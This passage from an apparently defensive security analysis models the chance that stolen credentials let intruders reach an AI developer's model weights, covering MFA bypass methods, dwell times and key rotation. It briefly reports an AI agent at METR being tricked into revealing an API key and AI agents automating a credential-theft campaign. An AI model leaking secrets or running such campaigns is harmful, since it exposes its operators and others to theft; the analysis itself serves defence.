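Here *N* is the number of records, *d* the share left after removing duplicates, *o* the share of the remaining records that belong to the organisation's own accounts, and *v* the share of those that work. *A* is the number of accounts and *T* the number of years. If a monitoring service sends the example developer 900 records in a year, removing duplicates might leave 300. Of these, 60 might belong to staff, contractors or software, and six of those 60 might still work. With 3,000 accounts, the rate would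 be 6/3,000, or 0.002 per account per year.

These numbers are invented, but one real data set shows how steep the reduction can be. In November 2025, malware called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through shared packages of JavaScript code and collected secrets from the machines that installed them. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 of these machines and found 294,842 secrets, only 33,185 of them distinct. It confirmed that at least 3,760 of those still worked. Removing duplicates left about one secret in nine, and testing confirmed about one in nine of the remainder, or one in 78 overall. The true number of working secrets is higher, because software can't automatically test every kind of secret.

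For an AI developer, separating staff accounts from customer accounts may reduce the count the most. A company with millions of customers will find their passwords in almost every large batch of logs, because customers log in on the company's website. The security team can identify staff accounts by, for example, the email address or the internal login page recorded in the log. It also has to look for credentials that don't include the company's name, such as those for an engineer's personal GitHub account that has access to company code.

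The result of the last step depends on when the credential is tested. If a session lasts 12 hours and the log goes on sale a week later, the token will fail the test, even though a thief could have used it before it expired. The developer should record when the theft took place and whether the credential worked then, or its estimate of the theft rate will be too low.

The rate of 0.002 already excludes credentials that no longer work, so the second quantity is only the chance that MFA or another check stops a thief who has a valid password or token.

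Verizon's data allow a rough check on the example developer's invented rate of six working credentials lost a year. Small organisations in the data had a median of seven credential leak events a year, and larger ones had about 20. If 20 events each exposed one credential, and 11 percent of those worked, as in the Shai-Hulud data, a larger organisation would lose about two working credentials a year. If 86 percent worked, as the expiry dates in Okta's sample might suggest, it would lose about 17. The invented rate falls within this range, but the range is wide, and Verizon's larger organisations may have many more than 3,000 accounts.

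### What a market cannot show

Criminal markets show only the credentials that someone offers for sale. A state that steals a researcher's login for an operation against the weights has no reason to sell it, and good reason to hide it from the companies that monitor the markets. States also have their own ways of obtaining logins. About a quarter of the espionage incidents in Verizon's data involved social engineering, and the attackers often cultivated the victim over a long period. For instance, they posed as recruiters or asked a programmer to help fix code that contained malware.

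The market rate is therefore a minimum for the rate of all credential theft, and a clean report from a monitoring service provides almost no evidence about OC4 and OC5 attackers. These attackers may still buy logins on criminal markets, because a purchased login is cheap and looks like ordinary crime. A developer has to rely on expert judgment to estimate the thefts that never reach a market.

Even for theft by criminals, a year without findings is only weak evidence that the rate is low. At the rate assumed here, thieves would steal an average of 0.3 credentials a year from the 150 accounts at the example developer that can reach the weights, and 74 percent of years would have no theft. After one year with no thefts, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the average is three a year, or 0.02 per account, which is ten times the assumed rate.

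The presence of a credential on a market can also mislead. Verizon found that 27 percent of ransomware victims had no known credential leak in the year before. Of the rest, half had one within the 95 days before the criminals named them publicly. An organisation with seven leaks scattered at random over a year would have at least one in any given 95 days about 88 percent of the time. Leaks come in bunches, which lowers that figure, but the 95-day window alone is not evidence that the leaks led to the attacks, although SpyCloud treats it as an early warning. A developer should still cancel a leaked credential at once, but it can't derive from these data how often a leak leads to a break-in.

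### The example developer's yearly chance

At 0.002 thefts of a valid credential per account a year, the example developer's 3,000 accounts would have an average of 3,000 × 0.002 = 6 thefts a year. The 150 accounts that can reach the weights would have an average of 150 × 0.002 = 0.3. The chance of at least one theft from those 150 accounts in a year is below 30 percent, because some years have two or more. If thefts happen independently and at a constant average rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of no theft is e^(−0.3), about 74 percent, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.3), about 26 percent. For all 3,000 accounts, the chance of at least one is more than 99 percent, so the developer should plan on the assumption that somebody always holds a working login to an account that can't reach the weights.

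However, thefts are not fully independent. An infostealer takes everything on a machine at once, about 50 credentials on average according to SpyCloud. In the Shai-Hulud data, GitGuardian found more than 10 secrets on about 30 percent of the machines and more than 100 on 5 percent. Of the machines, 59 percent were automated build and test servers rather than personal computers, and these servers can hold keys for a whole team. Thefts also cluster in time, because one successful campaign can hit many companies and employees in the same week.

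All three rows below have the same average of 0.3 thefts a year from the 150 accounts. In the second, an incident occurs once in ten years on average and exposes three accounts. In the third, a campaign occurs in one year in ten, and the average is 2.1 thefts in that year and 0.1 in each of the others.

| Pattern of thefts | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of two or more in a year |
|---|---|---|
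| Independent | 26% | 4% |
| Always three accounts at once | 10% | 10% |
| One campaign year in ten | 17% | 7% |

For a fixed average number of thefts, bunching lowers the chance of any theft in a given year, so the 26 percent estimate is on the high side. But bunching also raises the chance of losing several accounts together, which matters for multiparty authorization because it relies on a thief having only one. A developer that assumed thefts were independent would put the chance of two in a year at 4 percent, but the true figure could be more than twice that. Developers can correct for this by counting each infected machine or leak as one incident and recording how many accounts it exposed.

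Differences in theft rates between accounts can change the result even more. The calculation applies the average rate of all 3,000 accounts to the 150, but these belong to engineers, researchers and software, and are used and protected differently from the sales department's accounts. If they lose credentials at five times the average rate, because their machines hold more keys and run more outside code, the yearly chance of at least one theft is 78 percent. If stricter rules cut their rate to a fifth of the average, it is 6 percent. Verizon's data suggest that rates differ widely between organisations. If every organisation averaged seven leaks a year, fewer than one in 1,000 would have none in a given year, but more than a quarter of the ransomware victims had none.

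A developer would therefore do best to measure the rate for the 150 accounts directly. But at 0.3 thefts a year, it would wait ten years on average to see three. It can learn faster from more frequent events, such as malware that its software blocks on these employees' machines or keys that its scanners find in their code.

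## What missing or bypassed multifactor authentication adds to the risk

The example developer loses six valid credentials a year, but MFA or another check may still stop a thief who tries one. RAND assumes MFA even at SL1, but a company that has it may still have accounts without it. The chance that a stolen credential works is therefore an average over two kinds of account:

*w* = *u* × *w*₀ + (1 − *u*) × *w*₁

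Here *u* is the share of stolen credentials that belong to accounts without MFA, *w*₀ is the chance that one of these works, and *w*₁ is the chance that a credential works despite MFA. Researchers have measured *w*₁ fairly well for ordinary criminals, but *w*₁ is much less certain for an attacker who wants one particular developer's weights. *u* depends partly on accounts that the security team may have forgotten.

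### Microsoft's business accounts

The largest study of MFA comes from Microsoft, which runs the login service for many other organisations. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) covers accounts issued by employers and other institutions, using data from 22 April to 22 September 2022. If an account with MFA showed suspicious activity, the service automatically asked for the second proof of identity. Specialists later examined the logs of a sample of suspicious sessions, from accounts with and without MFA, and judged whether anyone had broken in.

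Because nobody could review every account by hand, the team used random samples of all accounts to estimate what fraction of the break-ins the specialists had caught. They then used that estimate to scale up the confirmed counts.

| | With MFA | Without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised accounts that specialists confirmed | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Estimated compromised accounts in total | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
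| Estimated share of accounts compromised | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

By this estimate, accounts with MFA had a 99.22 percent lower risk of compromise, but much of the difference comes from scaling up the confirmed cases to account for missed ones. The specialists confirmed only ten times as many compromises without MFA as with it. The ratio rises to 119 because they had apparently caught one in 39 of the compromises with MFA but only one in 466 of those without. An error in either fraction would change the ratio proportionally.

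The study was also observational. Employers decide which accounts get MFA, and those that require it probably take other precautions too, which would make MFA look more effective than it is. Some may reserve it for the accounts that attackers most want, which would make it look less effective than it is.

A smaller part of the study is more useful for a threat model because it starts with a stolen password. Meyer and colleagues took 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked and examined the 30 days before the leak was discovered. Attackers had tried the leaked password on 7,861 accounts that had MFA. MFA stopped 98.6 percent of these attacks, and the attackers got into the remaining accounts, about 113 (1.44 percent).

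Text codes failed in 1.66 percent of cases, codes from Microsoft's authentication app in 0.99 percent and prompts from the app in 0.97 percent. These rates imply that about two thirds of the accounts used text codes, so only about 25 of the failures were among app users. That is too few to tell whether the app's codes or its prompts are safer, but the rates suggest that both are safer than text codes.

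### Attackers who choose their target

The 1.44 percent rate in Microsoft's data is less reassuring for model weights, which are likely to attract different attackers. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, a Google study by Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), shows how much the result depends on the attacker. It examined login challenges, which are extra proofs that Google requests when a login looks suspicious. The study sampled challenges from February to May 2018, of which 300,000 went to automated bots, 50,867 to phishers who had collected passwords on a large scale, and 453 to attackers who had picked out 214 particular accounts.

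The table shows the share of challenges that the attackers did not pass, with the margin of error where it exceeds one percentage point.

| Challenge | Bots | Phishers | Targeted attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text code | 100% | 96% | 76% (±6) |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% (±9) |
| Code from an authentication app | 100% (±3) | 94% (±7) | Too few cases |
| Security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | Two of two |
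| Naming the last login location | 100% (±28) | 10% (±2) | Too few cases |

Targeted attackers passed 24 percent of the text-code challenges, while phishers passed 4 percent. For the prompts, the rates were 10 percent and 1 percent. Only about one challenge in 775 went to a targeted attacker, so an average over the whole data set would have hidden the difference.

A phisher with thousands of passwords loses little by giving up on one account and trying the next. An attacker who wants a particular account has to get past whatever protects it, and can spend days on research and phone calls. Doerfler and colleagues likewise suspected that attackers who went after specific people had better tools and more time for each victim.

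Successful attacks involved between one and nine challenges, and attackers went through as many as 12 before giving up on an account. The 24 percent is a rate per challenge, so the chance of eventually getting in is higher. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would pass at least one of three text-code challenges 56 percent of the time (1 − 0.76³) and at least one of three prompts 27 percent of the time. In practice the attempts are related, since an employee who has just refused a strange prompt may become suspicious and report it.

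These rates may be too high or too low for a frontier AI developer. The victims were users of consumer accounts in 2018, with no security department to warn them and no company device for the login system to check. But the attackers may also have been less capable than a state that wants model weights. Doerfler and colleagues did not always know which techniques the attackers had used.

### How attackers get past MFA

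A fake login page can relay a code only until the code expires. Codes from an app last about a minute at most, but text codes can stay valid for hours or days. Doerfler and colleagues thought prompts did better than text codes because a prompt shows the user what kind of device is trying to log in and where it is, which a text message doesn't.

When multifactor authentication relies on approval prompts sent to a phone, an attacker who knows the password can start one login after another until the account owner approves one by mistake or to stop the buzzing.

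Other attackers call the company's IT help desk, pose as an employee who has lost a phone, and ask staff to remove the second factor or register a new device. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes how the group UNC3944 targets help desks to get past MFA. It also reports a wider shift towards phone calls, with email phishing down to 6 percent of intrusions in 2025.

Companies cannot abolish resets, because real employees get locked out. Doerfler and colleagues found that even when people had signed up for two-step login and were using a familiar device, only 76 percent of prompts and 67 percent of security-key challenges led to a login on that attempt. Google (2019) said it did not challenge every login because of such friction and the risk of locking people out. Help-desk staff therefore receive many genuine requests that look much like an attacker's.

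A thief who steals a session token can bypass the second factor. Google Cloud reports that attackers now steal session cookies and long-lived OAuth tokens, which let an application act for a user without the password. Okta's sample, a single free batch of stolen data, contained many unexpired tokens.

Even a small share of stolen session tokens can raise the average success rate of stolen credentials well above the rate for passwords protected by MFA. Suppose one stolen credential in 20 is a live session token that works 80 percent of the time, and the rest are passwords that work 1.44 percent of the time. The average is then 0.95 × 1.44% + 0.05 × 80%, or about 5.4 percent, nearly four times the rate for passwords alone. If one in four were a live token, the average would be 21 percent. The shares are invented, but the example shows why a developer should not use Microsoft's figure for passwords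 as its *w*₁ for all stolen credentials.

A hardware key stops relayed logins. It also stops attacks that rely on repeated login prompts, because the owner can't approve a login from elsewhere. It does not stop a help desk from registering the attacker's own key, or an attacker from replaying a token that the server issued after the owner used the key. Malware on the employee's computer can also wait until the employee has logged in and then use that session. If the company keeps text codes as a backup for people who forget their key, an attacker can ask for a text code instead.

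Little statistical evidence shows that hardware keys stop skilled attackers. Only two targeted attacks in Google's data were on accounts protected by a security key. Both failed, but a key that stopped only 22 percent of attacks would still have a one in 20 chance of stopping both. The argument for hardware keys therefore rests on how they work, which is well understood. The developer still has to estimate how often attackers succeed through resets and tokens.

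### The Snowflake thefts

All these methods take some effort, and an attacker who finds an account without MFA needs none of them. The account may be a forgotten test account or a contractor's login outside the company's usual system. It may also use an old protocol that doesn't support a second factor, or belong to a program that can't supply one.

In 2024, a criminal group stole large amounts of data from accounts without MFA at Snowflake, which stores and analyses data in the cloud for other companies. At the time, Snowflake let its customers decide whether to require MFA. The group obtained logins that infostealers had copied and used them to log in as the customers' staff.

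The US Justice Department's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* reports that the hackers compromised at least 165 of the provider's customers and stole billions of records, including payroll data and passport numbers. The group collected more than $2.5 million in ransoms. The victim companies lost over $9.5 million, not counting the losses of their own customers, who numbered at least 100 million. The department does not name the provider, but Krebs (2026) identifies it as Snowflake in *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions* and lists Ticketmaster and Neiman Marcus among the victims. AT&T, another victim, lost records of the calls and texts of nearly all its mobile customers over six months of 2022.

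According to The Hacker News' *Snowflake Hacker Pleads Guilty Over Breaches Affecting at Least 100 Million People* (2026), Snowflake and the security company Mandiant warned 165 organisations of a possible exposure in 2024. Prosecutors now use the same figure for the number of customers the group broke into.

SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* reports that Mandiant, which investigated the thefts with Snowflake, traced every incident it handled to a customer's stolen credentials and found no evidence of a breach at Snowflake itself. Some of the infected computers belonged to contractors who also used them privately. At least 79.7 percent of the accounts the group used had credentials that were already exposed, in some cases years earlier. The affected customers did not have MFA, and they had no network allow lists, which would have restricted logins to approved addresses.

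After logging in, the group needed little skill. It used Snowflake's own web page and command-line program, and a common database tool, to see what each customer had stored and then copy it. The security vendor ThreatDown, citing Snowflake's preliminary findings, reports that an intruder also used a former Snowflake employee's personal credentials to enter demonstration accounts. Snowflake said these accounts were not connected to its production or corporate systems.

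We can't infer from this case what percentage of the thefts MFA would have stopped. Krebs reports that the group sought out stolen credentials for accounts that did not enforce MFA, so the victims were bound to lack it, and a list of victims leaves out logins that failed elsewhere. Such targeting can make the formula's *u*, the share of stolen credentials that belong to unprotected accounts, far larger than the share of all accounts without MFA.

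The aftermath also shows how slowly such gaps close. Snowflake first planned to block password-only logins by November 2025. Its *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* later moved the last phase to between August and October 2026. The first phase, which began in September 2025, required MFA only on the web page. Existing users could still log in through other tools with just a password, and older service accounts could keep using passwords. The 2024 group had used the command-line program as well as the web page, so this phase alone would not have blocked every route it took. The final phase exempts trial accounts and reader accounts.

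### Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft

In late November 2023, a group that the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, broke into Microsoft through an account without MFA. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and other security companies call it APT29 or Cozy Bear.

The group began with password spraying, trying a few common passwords on many accounts. In January, Microsoft (2024) explained that this version was unusually cautious. The attackers picked a limited number of accounts, made few attempts on each to avoid being blocked, and routed their traffic through home internet connections, where it mixed with that of ordinary users. One password worked on an old account in a test tenant, a separate part of Microsoft's cloud not used for its regular business.

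The attackers got from the test account to the company's email through an old test application with elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They created their own applications and a new user account to approve them. They then used the old application to give the new ones a role with access to mailboxes throughout the company's email system.

Midnight Blizzard used that access to copy emails and attachments from a very small percentage of Microsoft staff accounts, including those of senior leaders and of employees in the security and legal departments. According to Microsoft's first disclosure (2024), the group was initially trying to find out what the company knew about it. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and had no evidence at that point that the group had reached source code, customer environments, production systems or AI systems.

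The part about source code was outdated by March, when Microsoft (2024) reported in an update that the group had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. The group was using information from the stolen emails to get into other systems, and some of the emails contained secrets that customers and Microsoft had sent each other. The group had also increased some parts of its attack, with up to ten times as much password spraying in February as in January. Microsoft still had no evidence that the group had compromised the systems it hosts for customers.

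MFA would probably have stopped the attackers from logging in with the guessed password, and Microsoft says its current rules would require MFA if a team set up the same test tenant today. But after the first login, MFA on employees' accounts no longer helped, because the attackers read the mail through applications, which have machine identities and log in without a second factor. An inventory that covered only people's accounts would have missed the application the attackers used to do most of the damage.

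The group is also known for advanced attacks on authentication systems, but here it guessed a password. RAND's experts gave leading states only a 40 to 60 percent chance of success with password guessing, well below their chance with other credential attacks. A capable attacker will use a simple method if it works, so a developer can't assume that only amateurs will try its neglected accounts.

Average MFA coverage is a poor measure of exposure to password guessing. The risk depends on the number of accounts without MFA, which can be large in a big workforce even when coverage is high. Suppose the example developer has MFA on 98 percent of its 3,000 accounts, which leaves 60 without it. If each of those 60 has a 1 percent chance of using a password on the attacker's list, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 percent. With six such accounts the chance would be about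 6 percent, and with 600 a match would be almost certain.

### The example developer's successful logins

For stolen credentials, suppose that thefts fall on accounts at random, so that *u* is 2 percent. A stolen credential works 90 percent of the time without MFA, because device or network checks stop some thieves, and 5 percent of the time with MFA. The average is:

*w* = 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.018 + 0.049 = 0.067

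Six thefts a year then lead to about 0.40 successful logins a year (6 × 0.067), or one every two and a half years. About 27 percent of those logins (0.018/0.067) come from the 2 percent of accounts without MFA.

The 5 percent is the least certain of these inputs because it depends on the attacker and the kind of MFA. The next table varies only that number. The first row is an assumption about hardware keys, not a measurement.

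| Chance that a credential works despite MFA | Basis | Average chance | Successful logins a year | Share from accounts without MFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Assumed for hardware keys | 1.9% | 0.11 | 95% |
| 1.44% | Stolen passwords in Meyer and colleagues | 3.2% | 0.19 | 56% |
| 5% | Example developer | 6.7% | 0.40 | 27% |
| 10% | Targeted attackers against prompts in Doerfler and colleagues | 11.6% | 0.70 | 16% |
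| 24% | Targeted attackers against text codes in Doerfler and colleagues | 25.3% | 1.52 | 7% |

Extending MFA to the 60 exempt accounts would prevent about 0.1 successful logins a year in every row. That is more than half of the total for ordinary criminals with stolen passwords, but only about 5 percent for a skilled attacker who can defeat text codes a quarter of the time. Against that attacker, the developer would gain far more by replacing text codes with something stronger, after which nearly all the remaining risk would come from the exempt accounts.

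The last two rows probably still understate the risk, because a skilled attacker doesn't steal credentials at random. If the attacker looks for accounts without MFA, as the Snowflake group did, and two of the six stolen credentials belong to such accounts, the expected number of successful logins is 2 × 0.90 + 4 × 0.05, or 2.0 a year. That is five times the original estimate, even though MFA coverage is still 98 percent and MFA still fails 5 percent of the time.

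The estimate of 0.40 may also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that somebody tries every stolen credential. Doerfler and colleagues studied 400,000 Google accounts whose valid passwords phishers had obtained, and found that only 20.4 percent had any new login during roughly three months. Some thieves may have been waiting, and others may have wanted the password for a different service. The assumption is sensible for an AI developer's logins, but it may not hold if nobody has noticed them in a batch of stolen credentials.

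If the 150 accounts that can reach the weights have the same theft rate and MFA coverage as the other 2,850, they would lead to 0.3 × 0.067, or 0.02, successful logins a year, and the others would lead to 0.38. About 95 percent of the intruders who get in would therefore start from an account that cannot open the weight file.

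## How long stolen access lasts

The example developer expects about 0.40 successful logins with stolen credentials a year. How much harm each one can do depends partly on how long the access lasts, which involves three durations:

- The time from theft to first use starts when somebody copies the credential and ends when somebody logs in with it.
- The credential lifetime runs from the credential's issue until it expires or the company revokes it.
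- The dwell time runs from the intruder's first access until detection.

A thief has to use a stolen credential before it stops working, but can keep access long afterwards. Midnight Blizzard created new applications and a new user account inside Microsoft, so changing the password it had guessed would not have ended the group's access.

Suppose that a session token lasts 12 hours and a thief copies it at a random moment, when it has six hours left on average. The chance that it still works at first use is

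1 − (*τ*/*L*) × (1 − e^(−*L*/*τ*))

where *L* is the lifetime and *τ* the average time from theft to first use, if that time follows an exponential distribution. If the thief sells the token and the buyer takes a week on average to try it, it works 3.5 percent of the time. A key with a lifetime of 90 days would work 92 percent of the time. But if the thief's software tries each token after an hour on average, even the 12-hour token works 92 percent of the time. Short lifetimes therefore protect well against a slow trade in credentials and poorly against automated thieves.

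### From theft to first use

Some stolen credentials go unused for a long time. Some of those used in the Snowflake thefts had leaked years earlier and worked only because nobody had changed the passwords, though the attackers may have used them soon after getting them. Most of the phished Google accounts that Doerfler and colleagues followed had no new login during the study, so either the first login came too late for the study to record or nobody ever used the password.

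Criminal groups have almost eliminated the delay between one group breaking into a network and a second group gaining access to it. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median length of that delay fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The group that breaks in now often installs its partner's malware during the first infection instead of selling the access later. Google Cloud reports that 30 percent of ransomware operations in 2025 began with an earlier compromise of this kind, twice the share in 2024.

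The 22 seconds are counted from the break-in, so they are part of the dwell time and do not measure how quickly thieves use a stolen password. They matter here because a monitoring service has nothing to find when access never goes on sale. The partner may also wait before using the access, so a fast hand-off does not always lead to a fast attack.

AI agents can speed up credential theft. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case Mandiant investigated in the second quarter of 2026. An attacker, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems. The attacker then used an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions there to plan, build and run a campaign that compromised thousands of other organisations' credentials in less than six hours. The agents managed the search for vulnerable systems, fixed problems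 and switched between internet addresses. Because they worked from the victim's cloud, their traffic came from legitimate addresses.

The attacker took six hours to prepare and run the campaign, so a security team that checks for leaked credentials once a day could miss one like it entirely. Six hours is not the dwell time, since the attacker was already inside the first victim's cloud when the campaign began, nor is it the time until anyone used the stolen credentials. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said in The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) that criminals would gravitate to attacks too fast for defenders to respond to.

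The same Google group found a server that provides better evidence about first use. It held more than 23,800 stolen secrets and a dashboard that checked in real time which of them worked. A thief with such a tool can pick out short-lived credentials before they expire.

In September 2026, Google had not yet seen criminals run fully autonomous attacks. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that by November Google had seen attackers find and exploit software flaws with no human involved. Google also found that the attackers' agent tools give up stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch. So for now, agents may shorten dwell times as well as the time to first use, though Google expects them to become stealthier.

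### A signing key that outlived its retirement date

A developer can set the lifetime of most credentials in advance, but somebody has to enforce it. In 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a Microsoft key that was about seven years old to read email from 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes the group as affiliated with the Chinese state.

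The stolen credential was a signing key, which a login service uses to mark session tokens as genuine. The group could use it to produce valid tokens without knowing anyone's password. Microsoft had created the key for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how its email service checked tokens made the key work for organisations' accounts too.

Microsoft issued the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced keys of this kind infrequently and by hand, and they stopped in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. The responsible teams received no automatic alerts about the age of active keys. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June 2023, 27 months after the planned date.

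Nobody outside the group knows how long it held the key before using it. Microsoft suspects that the theft is connected to an intrusion between April and August 2021, but the Cyber Safety Review Board notes that Microsoft has produced no specific evidence of this. If the group stole the key then, it held the key for 21 to 25 months before the first known use in May 2023. Whenever the theft took place, the key would have been useless by May 2023 if Microsoft had retired it on schedule and its systems had stopped accepting it.

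The 2021 intrusion also began with a stolen credential. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft bought in April 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer a corporate login, and the group captured a token and used it to impersonate the engineer. The device had been compromised for about a year or more before the group entered Microsoft's network. Changing the password or token during that time would not have helped, because the group could have copied the new one from the same device.

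The known dwell time in the 2023 intrusion was much shorter. The group is first known to have read email on 15 May, and the US State Department noticed on 15 June through an alert it had written itself. The alert used a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. The intrusion may have started earlier, because Microsoft worked out the 15 May date from logs that it normally kept for only 30 days.

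The time it takes to revoke a misused AI service key can vary widely. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that an attacker tricked an AI agent at the research organisation METR into revealing a key, then used it for about three weeks. METR valued the stolen usage at about $600,000. Help Net Security describes a botnet that made millions of requests with leaked credentials before they were revoked after about 24 hours. Heavy use runs up a bill that somebody is likely to notice, but an intruder looking for model weights doesn't need to use the service heavily.

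### Measured dwell times

The best-known statistics on dwell time come from Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for victims. Its figures for 2025 draw on more than 500,000 hours of investigations.

| Intrusions investigated in 2025 | Dwell time |
|---|---|
| All | Median of 14 days (11 in 2024) |
| Espionage | Median of 122 days |
| North Korean IT workers | Median of 122 days |
| Intrusions with the BRICKSTORM malware | Average of 393 days |

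Compared with 2024, slightly fewer intrusions ended within a week and more lasted between a week and six months. Mandiant attributes this to the number of espionage and North Korean cases. In the North Korean cases, workers take remote jobs under false identities, so their employers give them valid logins. These cases are probably a better guide to credential theft than the overall median, because a thief with a researcher's login also looks like staff.

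A developer needs a model of detection to convert a median dwell time into an average. In the simplest model, the defender has the same chance *p* of noticing the intruder each day. The average dwell time is then 1/*p* days, and the median is ln(0.5)/ln(1 − *p*). If *p* is 5 percent, the average is 20 days and the median is about 13.5 days, close to Mandiant's 14. A median of 122 days corresponds to a daily chance of about 0.57 percent and an average of about 176 days.

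One value of *p* cannot fit all intrusions. At 5 percent a day, only one intruder in 500 would last beyond 122 days, yet half of the espionage intruders in Mandiant's cases did. A mixture of fast and slow cases is more realistic. Espionage groups made up 16 percent of the activity clusters that Mandiant tracked in 2025. If 16 percent of intrusions had a median of 122 days and the rest were short enough to keep the overall median at 14 days, the overall average would be about 42 days, three times the overall median.

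In this mixture, the slow 16 percent account for two thirds of the days intruders spend inside. The chance of detection seems to fall over time because the careless intruders get caught first. Of the intruders still unnoticed after 60 days, about 85 percent belong to the slow group.

### Cases missing from the dwell-time statistics

Dwell-time statistics cover only detected intrusions. If a fifth of intrusions are never detected, and the rest have a median of 14 days, the true median is about 20 days. The median changes little because it doesn't depend on how long the longest cases last, but the average could be almost any number.

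Even when an intrusion is detected, investigators may not be able to tell when it began. Many organisations delete logs after 90 days. Mandiant considers this retention period too short because intruders using BRICKSTORM stayed more than four times as long. Some attackers also delete logs. An investigator who dates the intrusion from the oldest surviving trace will then underestimate the dwell time.

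Ransomware biases the median in the same direction, because attackers who want a ransom have to announce themselves.

| Who first revealed the intrusion | All cases in 2025 | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

Someone who steals weights to use them has no reason to announce the theft with a ransom note. If the three ways of discovering an intrusion work independently and at constant rates, removing attackers' announcements would raise the overall median time to discovery from 14 to about 16 days. Outside parties may not notice the theft either, since the thief can run the stolen copy in private. Under the same assumptions, removing their warnings too would raise the median to about 27 days. The statistics include espionage cases, but these are a minority in the upper tail, so they barely affect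 the median.

In the RAND report, Nevo and colleagues state that most advanced intruders persist for years, and their footnote cites a study of how long software flaws remain unknown. The biases described above might seem to support their statement, but the study doesn't measure how long intruders stay. An attacker can use the same secret flaw for years in a series of short intrusions, and an intruder can remain in a network long after the company has fixed the flaw that let them in.

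Mandiant's data do not show that most such intrusions last for years. If espionage intrusions have a median duration of 122 days and a constant daily chance of detection, about 13 percent would last more than one year and under 2 percent more than two. Counting undetected cases, most intrusions could still last for years, but only if about half went undetected and those intruders stayed for at least two years. Detected cases cannot show whether this is so. A developer should treat "years" as a scenario for state attackers, not as a measured average.

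### The chance that an intruder is present

The rate of intrusions and their average length together give the chance that someone is inside on a particular day. At 0.40 intrusions a year and 20 days each, the example developer has an average of eight intruder-days a year, and 8/365 is about 0.022. If intrusions, like the thefts in the earlier calculation, start independently and at a constant rate, the chance that at least one intruder is present at any moment is

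1 − e^(−*λ* × *D*)

where *λ* is the number of intrusions per year and *D* is the average dwell time in years. The formula needs only the average, however much dwell times vary. A developer who enters the median instead will underestimate the risk whenever a few intrusions last much longer than the rest.

The table also includes the rate of 2.0 successful logins a year, which applied when the attacker looked for accounts without MFA.

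| Average dwell time | Basis | 0.40 intrusions a year | 2.0 intrusions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 5% daily chance of detection | 2% | 10% |
| 42 days | Mixture of fast and slow intruders | 4% | 21% |
| 176 days | Espionage median of 122 days | 18% | 62% |
| 200 days | Assumed | 20% | 67% |
| 393 days | BRICKSTORM average | 35% | 88% |

At the lower rate, the chance of at least one intrusion during the year is 33 percent in every row. Better detection doesn't change that, but it greatly reduces the chance that an intruder is present on a critical day, such as the day a training run saves its finished weights. To calculate the chance for a period of several days, the developer adds the length of the period to *D*. For a month, the chance that an intruder is present at some point is about 5 percent with an average dwell time of 20 days and 22 percent with 200.

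A careful estimate for the formula would measure the time until the intruder loses access, whereas dwell time ends at detection. An intruder may leave unnoticed, or may keep access for days while the security team investigates. Storm-0558 got into six more State Department accounts between 21 and 24 June, several days after the department had discovered the intrusion.

### FlipIt and the timing of resets

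A developer can also remove an undetected intruder by replacing the credentials the intruder depends on. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) analyzes how often to do this, using a mathematical game developed partly at the security company RSA.

Two players, a defender and an attacker, compete for one resource, such as a key or a server. Either can take control at any time by making a move, which has a fixed cost. For the defender a move might be replacing the key, and for the attacker it might be stealing it again. Neither player sees the other's moves, and a player learns who was in control only by moving. A move by the player who already has control is wasted. Each player's score is the share of time in control minus the average cost of moves:

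*β* = *γ* − *k* × *α*

Here *γ* is the share of time the player is in control, *α* is the number of moves the player makes per unit of time, and *k* is how much time in control the player would give up to avoid making one move, such as 30 days.

If the defender replaces a key every *δ* days and the attacker doesn't know when, a theft at a random moment gives the attacker *δ*/2 days of control on average. The theft is worthwhile only if that control is worth more to the attacker than the resources the theft requires. If those resources are worth 30 days of control, the attacker should give up once the defender replaces the key more often than every 60 days.

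If the defender replaces the key on a regular schedule, an attacker who learns the time of the last replacement can steal each new key immediately and keep control almost all the time. To make these attacks unprofitable, the defender has to replace the key more often than every 30 days. In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues derive both limits and criticise the common rule of resetting passwords every 90 days as predictable.

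Van Dijk and colleagues recommend replacing credentials at random intervals if the attacker can learn when the last replacement happened. If the intervals follow an exponential distribution, knowing that time does not help the attacker predict the next replacement. They prove that the attacker's best response is then to attack at regular intervals, as it would be without that knowledge. In their experiments, the defender did even better by waiting a fixed time after each replacement before starting the random interval.

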